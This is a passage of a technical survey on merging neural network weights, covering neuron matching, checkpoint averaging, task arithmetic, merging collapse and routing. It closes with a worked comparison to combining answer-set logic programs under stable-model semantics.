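A computer can find the swap by looking for the order that brings the two lists of weights closest together. In the original order the squared distance is (1 + 1)² + (−1 − 1)² = 8, and after the swap it is 0. This method, called weight matching, needs no data. Activation matching instead runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the neurons that respond alike. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1,000 possible orders, but standard algorithms find the best pairing within one layer without trying them all. Reordering one layer changes which connections line up in the next, so the program goes back over the layers until the match stops improving.

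Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) presented three matching algorithms in *Git Re-Basin* and used them to join two independently trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier, with no barrier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They argued that, after allowing for reordering, the low-loss settings of a network often form nearly a single basin, a region that one can cross in a straight line without the loss rising much. If this held for all networks, any two of the same shape trained on the same task could be averaged after matching, and premise 2 of the argument would not require a shared base model.

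The same paper contains a counterexample to the single-basin idea, and its success in matching networks depended on making them very wide. Width is the number of neurons (or, in image networks, channels) in each layer. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching failed to lower the barrier enough on CIFAR-10 until the ResNet was 32 times its usual width, which multiplies the weights in most layers by about a thousand. VGG-16, another classifier, had to be four times its usual width.

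Matching also gets harder with more than two networks. Git Re-Basin's method for many models matches each one in turn to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean need not lie in any basin, since the others may not yet be matched to each other.

In the temperature example, the mean of A and B has both weights at zero. A third network is equally far from that mean whichever way its neurons are ordered, so there is no basis for matching them. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* addresses this by merging the models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, which takes more computation. Crisostomi instead aligns all the models to one shared ordering, without using any of them as the reference. His method requires that following a neuron from A to B, from B to C and back to A leads to the original neuron.

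### Wide networks that need no matching

Ito and colleagues averaged pairs of separately trained classifiers without matching their neurons, and found that the accuracy of the average rose steadily with width until it was close to that of the originals. They were testing the usual explanation for the role of width, which was that more neurons allow more orderings and hence a better chance that one of them works. For the 32-times-wider ResNet, averaging lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without matching and 5.1 with it. For a VGG-11 network at 16 times its usual width, the drops were 1.3 and 7.0 points. These figures come from only three merges each and vary a good deal, but they don't suggest that such wide networks need matching. Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging also did little harm, so the networks had not just happened to learn the same order.

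A wider version of the temperature network shows how this can work. Give it four neurons, and let A use only the first two while B uses only the last two:

```
            input weights       output weights
A           1   −1    0    0    1    1    0    0
B           0    0    1   −1    0    0    1    1
average     ½   −½    ½   −½    ½    ½    ½    ½
```

In the averaged network, each pair of neurons produces ½|*x*|, and the output weights halve that again, so the two pairs together give ½|*x*|, half the correct output. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change its answer. But it makes the classifier less confident, which raises the loss. Ito and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores, and the loss barrier approaches zero only after that correction.

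In their account, a wide network behaves approximately like this example. Each network's weights produce almost no output when applied to the other's activations, so the average acts like an ensemble of the two, with both contributions shrunk at every layer. This works only if each network uses a small share of the directions available to it. When the researchers weakened weight decay, the part of training that pulls weights towards zero, the networks spread over more directions and averaging stopped working.

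Git Re-Basin's matching works when two networks have learned nearly the same thing but have their neurons in a different order. Very wide networks can instead be averaged because each has spare capacity for what the other has learned. The extra width takes a lot of computation, which limited the experiments to small image collections.

### Large transformers trained separately

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues argue in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that reordering neurons is too limited a repair for transformers, because a transformer's weights can change in many other ways without changing its output. For instance, an attention layer computes how much one word draws on another by multiplying a "query" by a "key". Suppose one model has a query weight of 10 and a key weight of 0.1, and another has 1 for both. The product is 1 in each model, but the averaged weights are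 5.5 and 0.55, whose product is about 3. Reordering can't fix this, because each model here has only one neuron of each kind. In a full-sized model, one can also preserve the output while transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and undoing it in the keys, or while rotating the coordinates of the activations throughout the network.

Li and Shen searched for the transformations that make averaging work. Their procedure starts from weight matching. It then picks a random point on the line between the two models, measures the loss there, and adjusts the transformations to lower it, repeating these steps tens of thousands of times. Both models still compute exactly what they did before, because the procedure uses only changes that cancel out within each model. Earlier versions transformed one model to fit the other, while Li and Shen transform both. They prove that transforming both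 adds no new possibilities, so the improvement must come from an easier search.

| Loss barrier after | Pythia-1B (text) | ViT-Large (images) |
|---|---|---|
| plain averaging | 4.60 | 6.47 |
| weight matching | 4.75 | 6.48 |
| learned matching (Theus and colleagues) | 0.42 | 1.23 |
| learned matching of both models (Li and Shen) | 0.23 | 0.66 |

ViT-Large is a transformer that classifies photographs into 1,000 classes. The two original networks classified 85.8 and 83.0 per cent of the test images correctly. Averaging their weights without matching produced a network that was right on 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing. After learned matching, accuracy stayed above 69 per cent at every point tested on the line between the two networks' weights.

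The ViT result also limits the conclusions we can draw from the wide classifiers. The missing correction does not explain the collapse, because rescaling the scores cannot fix a wrong choice of class. Among the Pythia models, the barrier after plain averaging falls unevenly with size, from 9.89 at 14 million weights to 3.74 at 6.9 billion. Even the average of the largest pair had a perplexity of 558, against about 13 for each model alone, so if width alone can make transformers safe to average, it must take models much wider than these.

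Learned matching worked well on some large models and badly on others. It lowered the perplexity of the midpoint of the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia pair to 15.7. For two models of similar size from another family, OLMo-7B, the midpoint stayed at 51.8, although each model alone scored around 11. Two 1.8-billion-weight models trained on quite different text collections fell in between. Their midpoint went from about 27,900 to 26.7, while the original models scored about 15. Li and Shen conclude that training data, starting weights and the course of training matter as well as size.

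The perplexities probably make the method look better than it is, because Li and Shen tuned the transformations on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on held-out text from the same collection. One-tenth of the way along the line, the matched Pythia-1B network had a perplexity of 13.0, well below that of either original network. The transformations can evidently fit the networks in between to Wikipedia, even though they cannot change how the original networks behave.

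Much of the damage remained on questions unrelated to the tuning. One of the original Pythia-1B models answered 83.9 per cent of a set of science questions correctly. Plain averaging reduced this to 35.5 per cent, and learned matching raised it only to 64.4 per cent. On an easy set of school science questions, the corresponding scores were 56.7, 29.1 and 37.2 per cent. Li and Shen suggest that tuning on more text might help, but nobody has yet shown this. For now, a low barrier on one kind of text is weak evidence that the averaged model has kept the original models' other abilities.

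### Starting from the same network

Networks that start from the same weights avoid most of these difficulties, because their neurons begin in the same order and their activations in the same coordinates. Suppose two hospitals fine-tune the temperature network slightly, one to (1.1, −1) and the other to (1, −0.9). Averaging the weights gives (1.05, −0.95). For a patient at 39 °C, the hospitals' networks output 2.2 and 2.0, and the averaged network outputs 2.1. For a patient at 35 °C, they output 2.0 and 1.8, and the averaged network outputs 1.9. In both cases the averaged network's output is exactly the average of the other two. In a larger network this is only approximately true. Small changes to the weights change the outputs roughly in proportion, and the error grows with about the square of the distance between the two networks' weights.

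Frankle and colleagues devised a test of how much shared training is enough. They make two copies of a partly trained network, finish training them on the same data in different random orders, and measure the barrier between the results. If the barrier is about zero, the network was already stable to the randomness of training when they copied it. Crisostomi recounts that image-recognition networks become stable early in training, and that copies made after that point end up in one linearly connected region.

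In 2022, Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues put averaging to practical use in *Model soups*. Developers usually fine-tune a base model many times with different settings and keep one version. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the weights of these versions, which produced a more accurate model that took no longer to run than a single version. In *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (2026), Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues credit this work with popularising weight interpolation. The averaged versions were all trained for the same task from the same base model, so the result doesn't show whether averaging can combine different skills.

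Models fine-tuned from the same base do not always average well. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) describes experiments with language models fine-tuned on different language pairs and then merged. Merging worked better when the models translated into the same language. Those merges covered more languages than the base model but still fell short of the best specialists. Fine-tuning had changed the upper layers, which produce the translation, in incompatible ways. The fine-tuned models mostly used the same neurons, so the failure did not come from differences in neuron order, and matching the neurons would do little to help.

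### Averaging along one training run

A network is most similar to its own earlier versions. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout pretraining, the long first training that produces a base model. Averaging recent checkpoints reduces the random noise that each training step adds to the weights. Statisticians knew this technique as Polyak averaging by 1992.

Developers usually reduce the same jitter by lowering the learning rate, the size of each training step, towards the end of the run. *WSM* (2025) connects the two methods mathematically, and a short calculation shows why they are related. Start from weights θ₀ and let *u*₁ to *u*₄ be the changes between successive checkpoints. The first checkpoint contains only *u*₁, and the fourth contains all four changes. The average of the four checkpoints is therefore

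θ₀ + *u*₁ + ¾*u*₂ + ½*u*₃ + ¼*u*₄

These are approximately the weights that training would have reached if each change had been smaller than the one before, as with a falling learning rate. They aren't exactly the same because a run with smaller steps would have passed through different weights and calculated different changes.

If this account is right, averaging should help while the learning rate is constant and add little once it falls. Curci and colleagues found this pattern in a family of models with about two billion weights. They averaged 15 checkpoints, spaced 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) apart, and tested the averaged models on several sets of reasoning and language questions. Averaging raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points when the learning rate was constant and by 0.1 to 0.5 points while it was falling.

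In their results, averaging gave most of the benefit of decaying the learning rate, without a separate decay run. After 629 billion tokens, averaging had raised the constant-rate model's score from 52.0 to 53.7 per cent, the same as the decayed model's. The decayed model was ahead by 0.2 points after 1,342 billion tokens and by 0.7 after 2,306 billion. Starting the decay from an averaged model gave no consistent further improvement.

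Other developers report similar gains on larger models. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* found that averaging checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant improved models, the largest of which had more than 100 billion weights. The averages also predicted how the models would perform after the learning rate was decayed. NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives a gain of 2 to 4 points while the learning rate was constant and a smaller gain during the decay. NVIDIA still chose an average of checkpoints as the base model for the next stage of training.

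Averages of checkpoints from one training run are the most dependable in this literature, but they combine a model only with slightly earlier versions of itself. Curci and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the gain from averaging and the distance between checkpoints. Adding artificial noise to late checkpoints recovered only a few tenths of a point. Checkpoints can also be too far apart. SmolLM3, a three-billion-weight model, has public checkpoints about 94 billion tokens apart. Averaging five of them from the constant-rate phase raised accuracy by 1.3 points, while averaging 15 raised it by only 0.1. During the decay phase, the widest average lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

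## Adding learned skills as differences between weights

Averaging the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base for different tasks keeps only half of each change. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, and let θ₀ + τ₁ and θ₀ + τ₂ be the weights after fine-tuning on each task. The average is θ₀ + ½τ₁ + ½τ₂. Someone who wants both skills in full might instead add both changes to the base, which gives θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂.

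In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues named such a change a task vector and tested what people can do with it. Its definition is a subtraction, weight by weight:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀

The edited model then has the weights

θ_new = θ₀ + λτ

where the scaling factor λ sets the strength of the edit. With λ = 1 the result is the fine-tuned model itself, and values between 0 and 1 give the models on the line between it and the base. A negative λ moves the weights away from the fine-tuned model, past the base. For several tasks, one adds up the task vectors first and then scales the sum. The researchers chose λ by trying several values on held-out examples, so the method needs some data even though it needs no further training.

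### The first experiments

The team fine-tuned copies of CLIP, a model that relates images to captions, on eight image tasks, such as recognising traffic signs or types of land in satellite photographs. A model made by adding two task vectors kept, on average, 98.9 per cent of the accuracy that the two fine-tuned models had on their own tasks. The best model made from all eight vectors kept 91.2 per cent.

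Subtracting a task vector made a model worse at that task. In the largest CLIP model, subtracting the matching vector lowered average accuracy on the eight tasks from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general photograph collection that served as a control, fell only from 75.5 to 72.9 per cent. A random vector of the same size left accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9 per cent, so the direction of the change mattered. Training the model directly to get the task wrong reduced accuracy on the task further, to 3.9 per cent, but also reduced accuracy on the control to 16.3 per cent.

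The same method worked on text. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model by today's standards, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments, which seems the more obvious remedy, left 1.8 per cent of outputs toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2.

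Task vectors also support analogies like the one with "king" and "queen". Suppose a task vector is the sum of a part for the skill and a part for the material, so that learning skill *s* on material *m* changes the weights by *s* + *m*. Three vectors then determine a fourth:

(*s*₂ + *m*₁) + (*s*₁ + *m*₂) − (*s*₁ + *m*₁) = *s*₂ + *m*₂

The researchers used this to judge whether Amazon reviews were positive without any labelled Amazon reviews. They took the vector for judging labelled Yelp reviews, added the vector for modelling plain Amazon text and subtracted the one for plain Yelp text. For a mid-sized T5 language model, this raised accuracy from 90.8 per cent with Yelp labels alone to 92.7 per cent. Training on Amazon labels would have given 93.2 per cent. The largest T5 model improved less, from 94.8 to 95.2 per cent.

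Tenenbaum and McCoy (2025), in *Additive Analogies Reveal Compositional Structure in Neural Network Weights*, apply this arithmetic to entire networks. They join all of a network's weights into one vector, as Mikolov's team had one vector for each word, and report that simple analogies between these vectors produce networks with new functions. If this holds up, weights have a structure similar to the one other researchers found in activations. But the work is a one-page conference abstract without success rates, so it is unclear how often the analogies work or for which functions.

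### Why one task vector can disturb another

A network with two weights is enough to show both success and failure. Let it score the urgency of a patient's case as

f(x) = θ · x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂

where x₁ is 1 for a patient with fever and x₂ is 1 for a patient over 65. Both base weights are zero. Task 1 is to give a younger patient with fever, (1, 0), a score of 2, so its task vector is (2, 0). Task 2 is to give an older patient without fever, (0, 1), a score of 3, so its vector is (0, 3). The sum of the vectors, (2, 3), gives both patients the right score.

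If task 2 is instead about an older patient *with* fever, (1, 1), who should again score 3, any two weights that add up to 3 will work. Training from zero reaches (1.5, 1.5), the smallest such change, because the patient has both features and every training step moves both weights equally. The sum of the task vectors is now (3.5, 1.5), which gives the younger patient 3.5 instead of 2 and the older one 5 instead of 3. Both scores are too high because each task raised the weight for fever and the sum includes both increases.

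Yet the weights (2, 1) get both patients right, and training on the two cases together would find them. Multiplying the sum by 0.6 also helps, giving nearly correct scores of 2.1 and 3.0, while plain averaging gives 1.75 and 2.5. Multiplying the first vector by ½ and the second by ⅔ before adding them gives exactly (2, 1). But someone with only the two task vectors and no cases from either task cannot work out these factors.

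Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, state what would have to be true for addition to work without such side effects. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on input x, and let α₁ to α_T be scaling factors for T tasks whose inputs do not overlap. Weight disentanglement means that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀ + α_tτ_t) if x is an input for task t

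f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + α_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ₀) if x is an input for none of the tasks

Each task's outputs then depend only on that task's vector, and outputs on all other inputs stay as they were in the base model. The paper formally defines this property as the output being a sum of terms, each zero outside one task's inputs, and shows that the two definitions are equivalent. A model can have this property and still do its tasks badly, because the property only rules out interference between tasks.

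The first version of the urgency network meets the first condition, because (0, 3) adds nothing to a younger patient's score and (2, 0) adds nothing to the score of an older patient without fever. It fails the second condition, because an older patient with fever belongs to neither task, yet adding both vectors raises this patient's score from the base network's 0 to 5. The second version fails even the first condition, because task 2's vector adds 1.5 to the younger patient's score.

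The definition also excludes some merges that people want. Crisostomi gives the example of a model that can code in Japanese. If a coding request written in Japanese belongs to both tasks, the definition doesn't apply, and if it belongs to neither, the merged model must answer as the base model would have. A perfectly disentangled merge would handle coding questions and Japanese questions separately, but coding in Japanese needs the two weight changes to interact usefully, which weight disentanglement doesn't guarantee.

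### Where disentanglement comes from

An earlier explanation was that fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, so the output changes in proportion to the weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a small change in each weight. If this approximation were exact, adding two task vectors would add their effects on the output. To test the explanation, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the same eight tasks as Ilharco's team, applied the sum of the task vectors to the linear approximation on the right-hand side, and compared it with the real network.

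| Smallest CLIP model tested, eight tasks | Average accuracy (%) | Share of single-task accuracy kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| base model | 48.4 | – |
| sum of task vectors, real network | 71.4 | 76.5 |
| same sum, linear version | 57.1 | 81.9 |
| vectors trained in the linear version | 76.5 | 85.4 |

Dropping the non-linear part lowered accuracy by 14 points, so linear behaviour near the base model doesn't fully explain why task vectors add. The linear version had less interference between tasks and kept a larger share of its single-task performance, but that performance was lower to begin with. Fine-tuning in the linear version from the start recovered most of that loss and gave the best merged model. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning shrank from 5.1 points to 3.4 in the largest CLIP model.

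The urgency network behaves exactly linearly and its task vectors still interfere, so proportionality isn't enough to prevent interference either. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that, in the linear case, adding τ₂ leaves the network's outputs on task 1 unchanged exactly when τ₂ · ∇f(x; θ₀) = 0 for every input x of task 1. In the urgency network the gradient is the input, so the condition becomes τ₂ · x = 0. The vector (0, 3) satisfies it for the younger patient, but (1.5, 1.5) does not.

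This condition compares a task vector with the other task's inputs. Comparing the two task vectors with each other can be misleading. Ilharco and colleagues found that their task vectors were nearly perpendicular, but even perpendicular vectors can interfere when added. For example, (2, 0) solves task 1, and (0, 3) solves the second version of task 2, since it also gives the older patient with fever a score of 3. These vectors are perpendicular, but their sum gives that patient 5. The vectors (2, −2) and (0, 3) are far from perpendicular, yet each solves its own task and their sum, (2, 1), solves both. However, training on task 1 alone provides no reason to lower the weight for age by 2.

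Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned from random weights instead of a pretrained model, the smallest network still learned single tasks, with an average accuracy of 48.5 per cent. But adding all the task vectors to the random weights gave an accuracy of 5.5 per cent, about the same as the untrained network's 5.3 per cent.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a well-trained base model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. They prove that this is sufficient for disentanglement, but only in the linear approximation, and they concede that real tasks often share features. As evidence, they show that the columns of CLIP's weight matrices are close to perpendicular, as their theory predicts. But random vectors with many entries are also nearly perpendicular, and networks with random weights don't show disentanglement. Their fine-tuning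 method, which pushes the columns of each weight change towards right angles, improved several ways of merging in their experiments, but the cause of disentanglement remains an open question.

### Opposite signs and current language models

Much of the work since 2022 tries to clean up task vectors before adding them. The best-known method, TIES, first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes in every layer and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then picks the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total change across the task vectors. Finally, it averages the changes with that sign and discards the others.

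Adding two changes to a weight may harm both tasks if one raises the weight and the other lowers it, but this doesn't always happen. In the urgency network, the vectors (2, 0) and (1.5, 1.5) interfere even though no signs clash. The vectors (2, −2) and (0, 3) have opposite signs on the second weight, yet their sum gives both patients the right score. TIES would discard the −2 because 3 is larger in magnitude, and end up with a multiple of (2, 3). No multiple of (2, 3) gives both patients the right score.

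TIES has not beaten plain addition on current language models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with three to eight billion weights. For each base model, the researchers used twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions, which different people had trained for different and sometimes conflicting purposes. They drew 15 random sets of each size up to ten versions, merged each set by all six methods and measured average accuracy on 16 standard tests.

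With Llama 3.2 3B and plain task arithmetic, only 20 per cent of merged pairs did better than the base model, compared with 80 per cent of sets of four and 100 per cent of sets of six or more. The base model scored 50.3 per cent, and the average change from that score rose from −0.27 points for pairs to +0.89 for all twelve models. The other three base models showed much the same pattern. TIES usually beat the base model as well, but its average gain stayed below 0.2 points, and on Qwen3 8B its merge of all twelve models scored slightly below the base. Two newer methods, which rework the main directions of the weight changes and had done well on image models, lost 2.4 and 5.4 points on average when merging twelve models.

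The gains from task arithmetic are small but not trivial, since only two of the twelve fine-tuned Llama 3B models beat their own base. Merging raised the score above the base level, so the models must have learned something useful in common. If merging had only cancelled the unrelated damage from each round of fine-tuning, the score should have just returned to the base level. According to Hitit and colleagues, plain addition is steady because it effectively averages diverse changes and so stays close to the base.

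This result differs from the one Ilharco's team reported, because the 16 tests measure general ability. A merge can raise the average score while losing most of the special skills that made a particular version useful. Separate research on whether specialised models keep those skills after merging has found less encouraging results.

### Merging collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned eight base models, with up to 14 billion weights, on eight language tasks each. They then merged the eight specialists from each base in five ways. Plain averaging lost between 14 and 29 per cent of the specialists' accuracy, depending on the base model, and these averages conceal very uneven results. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy in per cent was:

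| Task | Specialist | Plain average | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| what does a pronoun refer to? (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 |

The two failures look different. All five methods scored exactly 63.2 per cent on the question pairs, which suggests that the merged models gave every pair the same answer. The pronoun task has yes-or-no answers, so a model that had forgotten it should get about half of them right by guessing. The merged models got only 20 per cent right, so they were making a systematic error, perhaps answering as if they faced one of the other seven tasks.

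In a statistical test, the losses depended overwhelmingly on the task, and the merging method had no significant effect. DARE, which drops random parts of each task vector and enlarges the rest, still did much worse than the other methods on Llama 3.2 3B, losing 57 per cent where they lost between 17 and 22. But the tasks that failed did so under every method. Cao and colleagues also merged 25 groups of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the base model unchanged. In about two-thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30 per cent, and in only one group did every task stay within 10 per cent of its specialist.

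The researchers then tested whether four measures of conflict between task vectors, including the share of weights with opposite signs, could predict the losses for the 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B specialists. None correlated significantly with the losses under any merging method. With only 28 pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation, but the result gives little support to methods built around sign conflicts. The distance between the specialists' last-layer activations on the same inputs was a much better predictor. Greater distances went with greater losses for every method except DARE.

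They also used the measure to choose which tasks to merge. In one group of LoRA adapters, the worst task lost 70.8 per cent after merging with TIES. Replacing that task with others whose activations were closer to the rest of the group cut the worst loss to 17.8 per cent in one attempt and 19.1 per cent in another. Removing the worst member of a group was bound to help somewhat, so these two results are encouraging but weak evidence.

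The paper offers a theorem to explain the pattern. Let Δ be the largest distance between the activations of any two specialists, taken as a root mean square over inputs. Let D* be the smallest squared distance that a single merged model can keep from all the specialists at once, and *d* the number of activations in the layer. Then

Δ²/4 ≤ D* ≤ Δ² · *d* / (2(*d* + 1))

The floor follows from the triangle inequality. If two specialists' activations are 10 apart, any point is at least 5 from one of them, so D* is at least 5², or 25. The ceiling is just under 50 for a layer with thousands of activations. The paper's introduction presents the larger expression as the floor, but the theorem and its proof make it the ceiling. The framework comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that relates the error in a message to the number of bits sent. A single merged model receives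 no bits about which specialist to imitate. It would need that information to get the error below D*, and identifying one of eight specialists takes three bits.

The theorem is a weaker explanation of collapse than the experiments are. It assumes that every average of the specialists has a low loss, which is hard to reconcile with an average that has collapsed. The proof of the ceiling also assumes that an averaged network's activations are the average of the specialists' activations, and a low loss doesn't guarantee that. The floor needs neither assumption, but it limits how closely a model can match the specialists' activations, not how well it can do their tasks. It also applies to a model trained on all eight tasks together, which might answer everything correctly with activations unlike any specialist's.

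### Does mergeability belong to one model?

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Will it Merge?* that mergeability depends mainly on the individual weight change. If activations matter because specialists must be close to each other, mergeability would instead be a property of a group of models. They collected factual questions that Llama 3.2 3B got wrong and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each on the relevant Wikipedia page. This produced 639 adapters that each corrected one answer. They then merged each adapter repeatedly with random others and recorded how often the merged model still gave the corrected answer.

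How often a correction survived merging ranged from almost never to almost always. Adapters in the most durable group did about equally well whether they were merged with durable or fragile adapters. The best predictor of survival was how close the base model already was to the right answer, and the size of the weight change predicted almost nothing. Among 81 adapters for whole tasks, those that merged well were again mostly for tasks the base model already did well.

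This is what we would expect from averaging. Suppose training moves a model's output to the correct value, 2, and averaging its weights with those of an unrelated model halves that change. If the base model's output was 0, the merged model outputs 1, but if it was 1.8, the merged model outputs 1.9. The remaining error is smaller in the second case because the base model was already close. This suggests that merging best preserves skills the base model almost had, which would make it less useful for adding new ones.

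In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that the result comes from LoRA adapters and mostly from a single merging method. They fine-tuned CLIP models on 20 image tasks, merged all 190 pairs by five methods, and calculated 28 similarity measures for each pair. For each method, they fitted a weighted sum of these measures to predict how well a pair would merge, and tested it on pairs that included a task left out of the fitting.

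The predictions correlated with the real results at between 0.45 and 0.70, so they accounted for 20 to 49 per cent of the variation. The most important measures also differed between methods. On average, two methods shared only 64 per cent of their top five, and some measures predicted better results under one method and worse results under another. The most consistent predictor was the distance between the two models' gradients, the directions in which each model would need to change to reduce its error. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five methods.

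The two studies disagree less than their abstracts suggest. Rahamim and colleagues merged corrections of unrelated facts, so no partner was likely to be much worse than another. Zhou and colleagues merged whole tasks that may compete for the same features. A measure of pairs can also look like a property of one model. In Cao's data, the pronoun specialist's activations were far from those of nearly all the other seven models, so it would have merged badly with almost any of them. A more direct test would be to merge every model with every partner by every method, then calculate how much of the variation in results depends on the model alone. Until someone reports such a test, the best way for a developer to find out whether two models will merge well is to try it, which takes little compute.

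### Training a little more, or not merging at all

In the urgency network, the right scaling factors merged two interfering task vectors perfectly. This was possible because the network had only two weights, and scaled sums of two vectors pointing in different directions can produce any pair of values. A real network has millions or billions of weights and perhaps a dozen task vectors, whose scaled sums can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible weight settings.

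*A Broader Look at Model Merging* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better settings lie outside that sliver. Merging methods commonly use a small set of examples to choose the scaling factors. Yang's team used the same examples to continue training the merged weights. On nine image tasks with a small CLIP model, this raised accuracy by 9 to 20 points, depending on the merging method. The team then separated the part of the weight change that scaling the task vectors could have produced from the rest. That part alone changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, so practically all the improvement came from changes that task arithmetic could not have made.

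The advantage over scaling held even with one example per class. On the image tasks, training the untouched base model on these examples beat three of the four merging methods, even with their best scaling factors. Starting from a merged model worked better still, so the specialist models had contributed something. But Yang and colleagues had labelled examples from every task, and a developer with enough of those may have little need for other people's task vectors. Merging is most valuable when such data are missing, but without them nobody can choose the scaling factors well.

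In 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which develops the OLMo models, offered an alternative that leaves the experts' weights unchanged and routes between them. A router is a small component that selects which expert processes each input. In Cao's terms, it supplies the missing bits. In the urgency network, a router that sends the younger patient to the weights (2, 0) and the older one to (1.5, 1.5) gets both scores exactly right, with no scaling factors to choose. Unlike an ensemble, such a system doesn't have to run every expert on every input, but it must store them all.

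In return, routing gives up the ability to combine skills by adding their weight differences. A router works rather like an if-then rule placed in front of the networks, and the difficult cases become the inputs that fit no single expert. An older patient without fever, (0, 1), gets 0 from the first expert and 1.5 from the second, while the jointly trained weights (2, 1) would give 1. Many routers blend the outputs of several experts in such cases, and someone then has to check whether the blend is accurate.

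## Joining two programs that do not interfere

Adding two task vectors always produces a network, though not always a useful one. The nearest equivalent for logic programs is the union, which puts all the facts and rules of both programs into one file. If neither program uses `not`, the union keeps every conclusion of both and may add more. Suppose a hospital has these two programs:

```
% triage                           % infection control
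reading(ana, high).                abroad(ana).
fever(X) :- reading(X, high).      isolate(X) :- fever(X), abroad(X).
```

The triage program derives `fever(ana)`. The infection-control program derives nothing on its own because it has no temperature readings. Together they derive `isolate(ana)`. Without `not`, a rule can only require something to be present, so adding lines never blocks a derivation that worked before.

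However, the separate conclusions of two programs are not enough to predict the conclusions of their union. If someone deleted the isolation rule, the infection-control program's only conclusion would still be `abroad(ana)`, but the union would lose `isolate(ana)`.

### Negation and stable models

Now add the admission rule, `admit(X) :- fever(X), not cleared(X).`, to the triage program. On its own, this program derives `admit(ana)`. The discharge desk has a program of its own:

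```
signed_off(ana).
cleared(X) :- signed_off(X).
```

The union of the two programs derives `cleared(ana)` but no longer derives `admit(ana)`, although nobody changed or deleted a line. The hospital probably wants this result, because the admission rule depends on clearances and the discharge desk has them.

In other unions, the programs do interfere, and explaining how requires the exact definition of a stable model, which Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1988. To test whether a set of conclusions *M* is a stable model, one first deletes every rule that has a condition `not a` where *a* is in *M*, since that condition fails. One then removes the `not` conditions from the remaining rules, since they all hold. The resulting program has no negation, so a reasoner can derive its conclusions in the usual way. If they are exactly *M*, then *M* is a stable model.

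The program `p :- not q.` has one stable model, {p}. The program `q :- p.` also has one, the empty set, because nothing supplies p. For their union there are four candidates:

| Candidate | Rules left after the deletions | Conclusions derived |
|---|---|---|
| { } | `p.` and `q :- p.` | {p, q} |
| {p} | `p.` and `q :- p.` | {p, q} |
| {q} | `q :- p.` | { } |
| {p, q} | `q :- p.` | { } |

No candidate matches the conclusions derived from it, so the union has no stable model.

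Sensible-looking rules can have this form. One department might write `admit(ana) :- not on_ward(ana).` to avoid admitting her twice, and another might write `on_ward(X) :- admit(X).` to keep its bed list up to date. Each rule works alone, but neither specifies a time, and together they leave no consistent answer. A stable model has to cover the whole joined program, so the solver returns no conclusions about Ben either. A union without a stable model loses every conclusion at once, whereas the merged networks in Cao and colleagues' experiments lost some tasks almost completely and kept others nearly intact.

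### Modules as functions of their inputs

In *Achieving Compositionality of the Stable Model Semantics for SMODELS Programs*, Oikarinen and Janhunen (2008) prove when one can calculate the stable models of a union of programs from its parts. They specify which atoms (basic statements such as `cleared(ana)`) each program takes from outside. A module consists of rules, a list of input atoms, a list of output atoms, and a list of hidden atoms for its own use. Its rules may use an input atom as a condition but may not derive it.

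To find a module's stable models, one chooses which inputs are true, adds them as facts, computes the stable models of the resulting program, and repeats this for every choice of inputs. *The informal semantics of Answer Set Programming* (Denecker, Lierler and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar kind of module as a non-deterministic function. Each choice of inputs may lead to one set of outputs, several or none.

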